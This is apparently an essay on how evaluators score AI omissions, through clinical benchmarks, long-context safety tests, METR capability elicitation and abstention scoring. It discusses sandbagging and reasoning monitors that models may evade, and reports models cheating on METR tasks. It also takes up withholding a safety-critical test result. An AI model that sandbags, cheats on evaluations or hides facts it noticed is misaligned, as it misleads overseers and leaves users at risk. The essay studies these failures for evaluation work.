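The search case also matters to evaluators who plant facts. If the line about batch 14 looks out of place in the test log, an assistant with similar training might leave it out because it suspects an injection. The assistant would be withholding the line, but evaluators would learn little about how it treats genuine test results.

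### What the developers' rules would fault

OpenAI's rule against lying by omission covers only information that the assistant withholds deliberately, so an unintentional omission doesn't break it. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* classes such failures as execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. These are separate from misaligned goals, where the assistant pursues the wrong objective. An assistant that approves batch 14 because it missed a line has made an execution error. To reduce the impact of such errors, OpenAI wants the assistant to express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions.

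The company also commits to giving users of its consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. An answer that omits a failed pressure test falls short of that aim, whatever the model intended. But this is the company's commitment, not a standard for judging whether the model was honest.

OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes' summary of the update lists no change to the rule on withholding.

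In its comments on the search case, Anthropic also treats the model's own view of the omission as important. It accepts that not flagging a suspected injection may often be desirable. But whether or not the silence was desirable, Anthropic objects that the model seemed to represent it as concealment from the user. That objection wouldn't apply to a model that never registered the failed test.

A rule that requires a model to volunteer relevant information would be stricter. It would fault an assistant that registered the failed test but left it out without meaning to mislead, perhaps because the employee had asked only about the paperwork. It still wouldn't cover a true miss, because a model can't volunteer what it hasn't registered. Covering a true miss would take a rule about diligence, such as checking every test entry before approving a shipment. An assistant that broke this rule would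 be careless without being dishonest, and an evaluator could establish the carelessness without knowing what the model believed.

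## Tests of harm: counting omissions whatever their cause

A customer who receives batch 14 is harmed equally whether the assistant overlooked the failed test or withheld it, so a test of harm can score the answer without settling the cause. In its simplest form,

expected harm = sum over all relevant facts of (chance that the answer omits the fact × harm if it does)

Neither factor depends on the model's intent. The sum also includes lost information, such as the rules that compaction dropped in Chen's experiments, because the customer relies on the whole system, not just the model.

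The cause still matters for predicting the first factor. A model that misses lines at random will probably keep missing them at about the same rate. A model that withholds facts when it has something to gain might omit nothing in a test where it has nothing to gain, but omit a great deal in use. A harm score is good evidence only about conditions similar to the test's.

### Omitted advice in NOHARM

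Medical researchers already score omissions by their consequences. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 language models on 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. For each case they listed things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and checked which of them each model recommended. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each of the 4,249 options from 1 to 9:

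| Rating | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | Leaving the option out (mild, moderate or severe harm of omission) |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Nothing, because benefit and harm are too close |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Recommending the option (mild, moderate or severe harm of commission) |

The worst model made at least one severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors but 50.2% of all harmful errors. The 76.6% partly reflects which options were on the lists, since omissions would also have made up most of the severe errors (63.9%) of a program that picked options at random.

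Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommends reassurance and nothing else. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model. A test that counted only false or dangerous statements would have recorded few errors for it.

The study's 2026 revision describes these potential harms as indicators based on the rating lists, not rates of injury, and assumes that the doctor treats the answer as complete. Its automated grader often marked an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later medical benchmark, cites NOHARM for a worst rate of 24.6% across 20 models and four clinical AI tools. That figure apparently comes from the revision.

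NOHARM doesn't measure unused information, because the missing item is usually advice the model should have supplied itself. In one example from the revised version, a patient with melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion, and her doctor asks whether treatment can continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions the severe reaction but draws a worse medical conclusion from it than GPT-5.5 does. Gemini suggests a cautious second attempt, while GPT-5.5 recommends holding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist.

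For batch 14, the failed pressure test is a supplied fact, while "have an outside laboratory repeat the test" would be advice. Omitting either could do harm. An evaluator can tell them apart by checking whether the missing item appears in the file.

### Omitted facts in clinical notes

A clinical note mostly records what someone said or measured, so what it omits is more often a fact that was supplied. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, counts an omission when the patient's record contains evidence for a required item and the summary does not document it. It counts unsupported statements and contradictions separately.

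The separation can change the verdict on a model. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning and found these average numbers of errors per record:

| Error | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

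The models look as safe as the physicians if only fabrications are counted, but they omitted more than twice as much. Some of what they omitted may have been judgements rather than supplied facts, because the records also include assessments such as a poisoning severity score.

A count of errors doesn't show how much harm they could do. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. It found omissions and hallucinations but reported that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

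In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) also graded the severity of errors. They tested three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from the conversation, on 142 consultations. Some consultations were recorded and others were written for the study. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that survived a strict review, and 15.4% had an omission. Other errors included invented patient identities and physical examinations that never took place. When a physician regraded 20 of the errors on the same severity scale, 16 grades matched the originals and the other four were higher.

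Omissions were 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues verified, but 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Part of the gap may come from how reviewers decide what counts. In the most quoted comparison, Asgari and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. Because these percentages have different bases, dividing one by the other doesn't give the ratio of omissions to hallucinations.

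In *Dont ignore omissions!* (2026), Ehud Reiter argues that research on language generation neglects omissions, partly because they are harder to detect. He searched the papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference in the field, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". At EMNLP, another large conference, the counts were 64 and 1. In a collection of papers up to early 2024, hits for "hallucination" outnumbered those for "omission" by only about five to one.

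A keyword search misses papers that study the same problem as "completeness" or "recall", so the true count is surely above zero. The clinical audits also show that medical researchers have not ignored omissions. But Reiter's claim is about language-processing research, where differences in vocabulary alone probably don't explain such a large imbalance. Studies of harm are rarer still. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analysed possible harm to patients.

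It is less clear whether readers overlook omissions more than other errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that clinicians may be less likely to notice an omission than a visible mistake. If so, counting omissions would understate their danger. But Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

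### Whether safe behaviour holds on longer inputs

A model that behaves safely with a one-page memo may not do so with a 300-page file. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Refusals Fail* using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts for agents to carry out with simulated tools. They chose the easiest tasks, which come with step-by-step instructions, and padded them with up to 200,000 tokens.

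When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell by about 10 points. The refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40% for GPT-4.1-nano but fell for Grok 4 Fast, from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the original rate according to its results section.

The failures on harmless tasks most resemble unused information, because the instructions were in the context window and the agents didn't carry them out. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok declined more slowly on harmful tasks when the padding came before the task, which suggests distance from the instructions played a part. But Hadeliya and colleagues didn't check whether the agents could still recite the instructions, so Grok's zero may reflect a general breakdown.

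The changes in refusals are a general change in behaviour, because an agent that carries out a harmful request has read it and has not missed any supplied fact. Refusal rates are also an unreliable guide to harm. Grok refused less often on long inputs but completed much less of the harmful work. Some agents refused only after several tool calls, when a real agent might already have done damage.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, paired 1,543 instructions that invite an unsafe answer with related documents, about 5,400 words long on average. These are the percentages of safe results for three of the 16 models, all of them old now. The last column squares the first:

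| Model | Instruction alone | With the document | Square of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

The scores with and without a document follow different rules. With a document, a case counts as safe only if the model answers safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. Without a document, one safe answer is enough. Even if the document had no effect, the score would fall to the square of the no-document score if the two answers were independent. This difference in scoring could account for most of Haiku's drop but less than a third of Llama's.

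Lu and colleagues also varied the documents. The four models they tested were least safe with relevant text, and about equally safe with random words and with documents on other subjects. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply when it was given the 500 most relevant words, then barely changed as more text was added. LongSafety's instructions include requests to summarize illegal methods. A model that complies is using the document effectively, so the result is a change of behaviour and close to the opposite of unused information.

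Neither study shows how often a model misses a warning in a long text. An evaluator could measure that by putting the failed pressure test in files of 10, 100 and 300 pages and counting how often the assistant approves the batch.

### Deciding which facts the answer needed

Scoring by result requires someone to decide which facts mattered, and that decision can change the score more than the model being tested does. Fox and colleagues first told the reviewing model to reject any finding it could defensibly reject, then reviewed a fifth of their notes again with a lenient instruction. The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different AI judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042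 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The evaluator can reduce this problem by listing the required facts before she sees any answer. Reiter recommends asking what the text must contain to serve its purpose. For the shipping question, the list could consist of the failed test and the rule that bars shipping. The materials certificate doesn't belong on it. A reply of "No, it can't ship" omits the reason but doesn't put a faulty part in anyone's hands, so she could require the correct decision and score the explanation separately.

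*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a larger scale. The researchers listed facts from each transcript and graded the important ones as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two AI models grading severity without written criteria barely agreed (0.177 on a similar scale). Agreement rose to 0.662 with written criteria, but that comparison also used different graders and a larger set of facts, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. Where graders still disagreed, the researchers took the lower grade.

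A list also makes omissions easier to find because it gives the judge specific facts to look for, which an open question such as "is anything missing?" does not. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it lacked a fact, where guessing would give 50%.

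Listing the transcript's facts and checking each one against the note worked better, but still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version flagged 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. An evaluator who planted the failed test herself has an easier job because she knows which fact to look for.

### Keeping hindsight out of the list

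After a part has burst, the line on page 212 seems impossible to miss, and several other lines may start to look like warnings, so a list written then will probably be too long. Whoever writes the list should use only the file and the question, and should finish it before she knows what any model answered or what happened to the batch.

A list written early can still be long. Fox and colleagues separated core facts from background, but their automated lists still averaged 25 to 33 core facts per consultation, depending on the source, compared with 24 on lists people wrote. Severity grades limit the effect of a long list. In NOHARM, a harm counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, and otherwise dropped to a lower level.

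The grades can also weight the score. The earlier example reply, which reports batch 14's nine passed tests and omits the one failure, had a completeness of 0.90. The revised NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. If each pass counts as mild and the failure as severe, the reply scores 9 / (9 + 24) = 0.27. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, so the weights don't show that a severe omission is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

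Evaluators can also check the list by applying it to people. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the 53 notes from one collection, their AI auditor found 1,030 discrepancies, more than half of them missing facts, and rated 345 of the 1,030 critical. Either clinicians routinely leave out important information or the standard is stricter than clinical practice requires. In both cases, a model's failure to meet the standard doesn't by itself show that the model is less safe than a person. For batch 14, the evaluator could give the same file and question to a few quality managers and see which of the required facts they report.

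### Answers that report everything

A model could avoid omissions by copying out everything in the file about every batch. The employee would then be little better off, because she would still have to find the failed test herself.

Penalizing irrelevant content removes the incentive to include it. NOHARM's Restraint measure is the number of recommended actions that experts rated appropriate, divided by the number they rated either appropriate or equivocal. By the same logic, a reply that reports the two facts needed for the shipping decision and 38 irrelevant ones would score 2/40, or 0.05.

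A restraint score can't replace a count of omissions. Among the single models, o3-mini had the highest restraint score, 69.3%, but it included every important action in only 28.2% of cases, the lowest share. Across 177 single models and combinations of models, overall safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. The average number of recommendations per case ranged from 5.1 to 14.4 and had no clear relation to the number of harmful errors.

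Adding scores for completeness and brevity together can also hide omissions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries. The AI summaries were less complete (median 4.5 out of 5, versus 5.0) but more concise (5.0 versus 4.5), and the median totals were identical. Yet both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%.

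Credit for brevity shouldn't offset the penalty for leaving out the failed test. The evaluator can report separate scores for brevity and omissions, or cap the length of the reply and count severe omissions within that limit. One condition of the revised NOHARM has a target of about 200 words, which is enough for the failed test and the shipping rule but not for the whole test log.

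## Dangerous-capability tests: when a missed fact makes a model look safe

An assistant that misses the failed pressure test gets a worse safety score in a test of harm. Other safety evaluations measure the most a model could do, for example whether it could break into a company's network without help. Failure in these tests is reassuring, so a missed fact makes the model look safer.

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to break into an isolated practice network and gives it the network's 300-page manual. A line on page 212 shows that one device still has its factory password. The agent has the whole manual in its context window but overlooks that line and never gets in. The same model might succeed if someone first asked it to list every device and its settings, but a reader who sees only the result may conclude that it can't break into such a network.

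For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a provider's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Counting every miss as a failure is cautious when evaluating harm, but an evaluator who does only that when testing for dangerous capabilities may underestimate the danger.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose methods, including better prompts, further training and tools, are meant to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessment gave the developer only 50% on this point, partly because the developer had not shown that its effort would match that of someone planning misuse.

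*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work on certain agent tasks in which changing the elicitation affected performance much more than changing the model version. It concludes that a capability claim that omits how the evaluator elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration.

The work it cites comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give three reasons for not testing a model just in the form its developer supplies. Someone may steal or retrain it, users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and a developer could have adjusted it to fail the particular tasks in the test.

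The guidelines have the evaluator improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three classes:

| Class | Example involving information | What to do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix the problem and rerun, patch the run, or count it as a success |
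| Real: no obvious fix | The model struggles to use information from earlier in the context | Leave the failure, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks |
| Tradeoff: an easy fix here may cause problems elsewhere | The model's summary is too short and omits something important | Treat it as spurious, or improve it on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

Some of the spurious failures would count as good behavior in a test of harm. METR's list includes refusing on ethical grounds and waiting for approval. Holding batch 14 until the quality manager approves is good behavior, but stopping for approval in a capability test doesn't show that the agent can't finish the task.

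The guidelines would apparently put the overlooked password line in the "real" class. That fits a model that keeps missing the line whatever the evaluator tries, but some misses are easy to fix, as when Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge every student on a list in turn. An evaluator therefore can't classify a miss until she has tried to fix it. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the classes behave as described. It also warns that the procedure can underestimate a model if evaluators misclassify a fixable failure as real, and overestimate it if they treat a real failure as spurious.

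### Two reports from METR

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes a similar sequence of steps. The evaluators choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then make about 1,000 runs on a larger set and check whether the model cheated or ran short of tokens.

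In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. When its staff read failed runs, they found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because staff examined only failures and didn't look for successes that shouldn't have counted.

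The report also gives a more generous estimate of the horizon, about 5 hours 15 minutes, which leaves out the seven tasks and counts as successes 14 runs in which the model had cheated. METR took 20 hours as an upper limit for OpenAI's models over the next six months, and judged that even this would be too short for the risks it was assessing. A reader can therefore disagree with METR about how to score the failures and still accept its conclusion.

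GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the affected runs are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model fell short of fully automating AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

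When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the 95% interval around its 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. A missed fact lowers a score rather than inflating it as cheating does, but discarding every run with a missed fact could cause a similar problem, because long tasks give a model more text in which to miss something.

### One model, two harnesses

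ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, is a harmless example of how much a repair can change a score. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on whether the model solves the levels and how many actions it takes compared with people.

In September 2026, the organization behind the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

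| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness, but they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

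OpenAI had described the problem in July, when it investigated low scores from GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

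The September gap shows that Astra could score above 62.7%. If a dangerous-capability test with a danger threshold of 80% had produced the same numbers, testing with the Standard harness alone would have rated the model safe. The repair was also easy to obtain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and that it cost less to run at every effort setting.

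But the gap does not show that Astra overlooked anything in its context window. Once the harness discards reasoning, Astra can't recover it by reading more carefully. Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores are consistent with this, because they measure how well it finds text that is still in the window. ARC Prize also changed both settings at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

The harness also did not solve the puzzles by itself. Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar settings, although on a different set of games. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the changed settings in a footnote, which makes the model's improvement look larger than it was.

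ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a test of whether a model can decide what to remember, and as a common basis for comparing companies. Those are sensible aims for a test of general intelligence, but the higher score matters more for a dangerous-capability test, because a person planning misuse has no reason to choose the harness that makes the model forget. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores, and does not claim that either one shows Astra to be artificial general intelligence.

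Context management doesn't always improve performance. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simple harness that compacted context automatically, the model seemed to do worse than with METR's usual harness. It did worse still with OpenAI's Codex harness, where its estimated time horizon was under an hour. The task sets differed, and METR had spent much less time refining the compaction harness. Still, the problem looks more like a tradeoff than a spurious failure with a universal fix.

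Fixes designed for one task can transfer even less well. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score shows what the model and harness can do together on that game, but would be a poor guide to their performance on a new one.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could because of the consequences it expects from a good result. This is often called sandbagging. To show that a model sandbagged, an evaluator needs evidence that it could have done the task and that it held back for this reason. The overlooked password line is evidence of neither, because a model that missed the line through careless reading and one that pretended to miss it would produce the same failed run.

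Removing the cause of a miss can help show whether the agent has the ability, but not whether it held back earlier. If the agent gets into the network after being asked to list every device, it has the ability, which is enough to raise its score on a capability test. The earlier failure may still have been deliberate, because the request for a list could have changed what the model noticed or what it was willing to show. If the agent still fails, it may lack the ability or may still be holding back.

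METR's guidelines suggest testing the evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a certain password. The evaluator knows the model has the ability, so if her elicitation can't bring it out without the password, low scores from other models are weaker evidence that they are safe.

A model's written reasoning can also provide evidence. METR examined 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts with visible reasoning, reading 30 by hand and running an AI monitor on the other 51. The monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but review showed that all seven were false alarms. In an earlier check, the same type of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it would probably miss some real ones too.

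METR concluded that significant sandbagging was unlikely but had no good way to rule it out. It expected the model to recognize the tasks as tests fairly easily. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Checks that depend on reading a model's reasoning may be getting weaker. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning needed for complex tasks.

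### Reporting the score with and without the repair

When a model misses a fact in its context during a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator should record the miss as a failure, try to fix its cause, and report the scores from before and after the fix. The first score describes the model in the configuration tested, while the second is a better guide to what others might get the model to do. Even the second score is a lower bound on that capability.

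The repair must not do the task for the model. Telling the agent to read page 212 gives away something the test partly required it to find. Asking it to list every device and its settings is fairer, because someone who had never seen the manual could make the same request. METR applies a similar standard when it classifies spurious failures of behaviour, which an attentive person without expertise or special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct.

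Rerunning only the failures would also inflate the score. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt and fails 50 of 100 runs, rerunning those 50 without any repair would add about 25 successes and raise the score to about 75%. The evaluator should instead do 100 new runs with the repair and change nothing else. If she also wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve, she can separately report the success rate over several attempts.

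*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends publishing the elicitation conditions with the score, so that others know what the developer did and didn't try. It also recommends elicitation testing before release if the developer can't control the model afterwards, as when anyone can download it. If the original score is below the danger threshold and the repaired score is above it, the developer should treat the model as having the capability, because others can make the same repair.

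## Five scoring rules applied to the same results

An evaluator who has sorted the assistant's replies still has to turn them into an error rate. Take an invented set of results. She asks 200 times whether batch 14 can ship, using a file that contains both the failed pressure test and the rule that bars shipping, and gets these replies:

- 150 use the failed test and advise against shipping.
- 20 say that the file reports no failed test.
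- 15 approve the batch because its certificates are in order, with no sign that the model registered the failure.
- 10 say that the assistant could not settle the question and refer the employee to the test log.
- 5 approve the batch without mentioning the failure, although the model noted it in its written reasoning.

Her error rate depends on which replies she counts:

| What counts as an error | Runs | Error rate | Claim it supports |
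|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding only | 5 | 2.5% | Honesty |
| False denials only | 20 | 10% | Accuracy of statements about the file |
| Any reply that leaves the employee uninformed and unwarned | 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 | 20% | Harm |
| Any reply that does not use the fact | 50 | 25% | Performance in this setup |

The 2.5% is a minimum, because the model may have withheld the failure in some of the 15 silent omissions without leaving a trace. As with MASK's lying rates, a comparison between models should leave out runs in which the model may never have registered the fact. Evidence that it registered the failure exists for 155 runs (the 150 correct ones and these five), so the rate for this comparison is 5/155, or 3.2%.

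The 10% is the share of employees who read a false statement about the file. A developer could cut that share to zero by training the model to talk about the certificates instead, but this wouldn't help any of those employees. The 20 denials would become silent omissions, and 40 of the 200 employees would still get approval for a faulty batch.

The 20% figure measures that outcome directly. In that figure, the ten abstentions count as harmless, which assumes the employee checks the log. Severity grades would change nothing here, because only one fact is involved.

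In 25% of runs, the employee didn't get the answer that the file supports. In a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator would treat the same result as a success rate of at least 75%, and report it with and without a repair.

Chance also affects these figures. With 200 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 1% to 6% for the withholding rate and 15% to 26% for the harm rate.

### When the line was not in the window

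Suppose that in 8 of the 15 silent omissions, a compaction summary had dropped the line about the failed test. The employee is just as uninformed, so the system's harm rate is still 40/200, or 20%. A fifth rule counts an omission as the model's error only if the missing information was in its window. This removes the eight runs from both the errors and the total, so the model's rate becomes 32/192, or about 16.7%.

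To apply this rule fairly, the evaluator has to check the window in all 200 runs, not just the failures. If the summary had also dropped the line in two of the abstentions, the evaluator would exclude those runs too, and the rate would be 32/190, or 16.8%. The difference is small here but would be larger if compaction often dropped the line.

Someone is still responsible for the eight runs. If a separate program writes the summary for the harness, the obvious candidate is the harness's operator, who can change that program or pin the line. In the comparison of summaries by Ying and colleagues, failures that followed a summary without the rules would not count against the tested models under the fifth scoring rule, because the researchers' own software had left the rules out.

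If the tested model wrote the summary itself, the line was in its context window while it was summarizing but not when it answered the employee, so the rule has to specify which time counts. It seems fairest to treat summarizing as a separate task and report how many of the model's summaries kept the line. Otherwise, a model could improve its score by omitting from its summaries anything it might later get wrong.

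Whoever gave the assistant its tools may share responsibility. Ying and colleagues also ran 300 trials in which agents had lost the rules but had no tool for breaking them, and none lost control. That is true almost by definition, but it suggests a safeguard. If the assistant can advise on batch 14 but not release it, a person has another chance to look at the log.

The model also made an error in the eight runs. It approved a batch without a pressure-test result in its window, when it should have replied that the result was missing. Removing these runs discards evidence about how cautious the model is. The evaluator could score them separately, with abstention as the correct reply, and the model would fail all eight.

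### Scoring that rewards abstention

The harm rate and the 25% rate differ only in how they treat the ten abstentions. A model that always abstained would have a perfect harm rate. The 25% rate counts an abstention the same as a false denial, so a model that is unsure scores best by guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing in this way. Nine of the ten that they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to each question and telling the model how the scoring works. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

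p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2. The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists the penalty at this threshold as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, gives the correct figure of 3.

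These are the average scores for the 200 runs. The last column shows what happens if a grader mistakes the 20 false denials for abstentions:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score, denials as wrong answers | Score, denials as abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.05 | −0.15 |

The assistant answers in 190 runs and is right in 150 of them, or 79%. If t is above 0.79, it would score better by always abstaining.

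Kalai and colleagues gave four current models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) more than 4,000 short factual questions and told them the scoring rule. All four also had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9 points.

One simple remedy is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers are inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of the total to 14%.

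Stating a penalty doesn't ensure that a model takes it into account. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the proposal on 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have risen or stayed the same. Much of the increase therefore came from how the prompt offered abstention rather than from the stated penalty. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

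Real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The employee asks only whether the batch can ship. If the evaluator wants to know how the assistant handles that question, she can apply the penalty without mentioning it in the prompt. This would also test whether the assistant recognizes that a mistake would be serious.

### Why a denial counts as an answer

A grader might read "The file reports no failed test" as "I found nothing" and record it as an abstention. At t = 0.75, that would raise the assistant's score from 0.15 to 0.45.

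But the denial is a claim about the file that the employee can act on, and here it is false. If every test of batch 14 had passed, the same sentence would be true and should earn a point, while an abstention would earn nothing. If graders treated denials as abstentions, a model could deny every failure in every file without losing a point.

Graders can differ widely on what counts as an abstention. For one model in Moon's study, an AI grader that judged the content of replies classed 20% of them as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. An evaluator should therefore decide how to class borderline wordings before grading. For example, the employee could reasonably accept "I found no failed test, but I may have missed entries, so please check the log" as an abstention, because it warns her.

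Silent omissions fit this scoring scheme less well. Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", and they list omitting details among the ways to signal uncertainty. Omitting details makes sense for a birthday, where "sometime in autumn" is better than an invented date, but the detail omitted about batch 14 is the reason not to ship it.

The shipping question reveals the omission because it requires a yes or no answer, and "yes" is wrong. But if the employee had asked for a summary of the batch's status, the assistant could have replied, "The materials certificate and the packaging approval are in order." Both statements are true, so a grader who checked only the statements in the reply would give it full marks.

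### When instructions against fabrication cause missed facts

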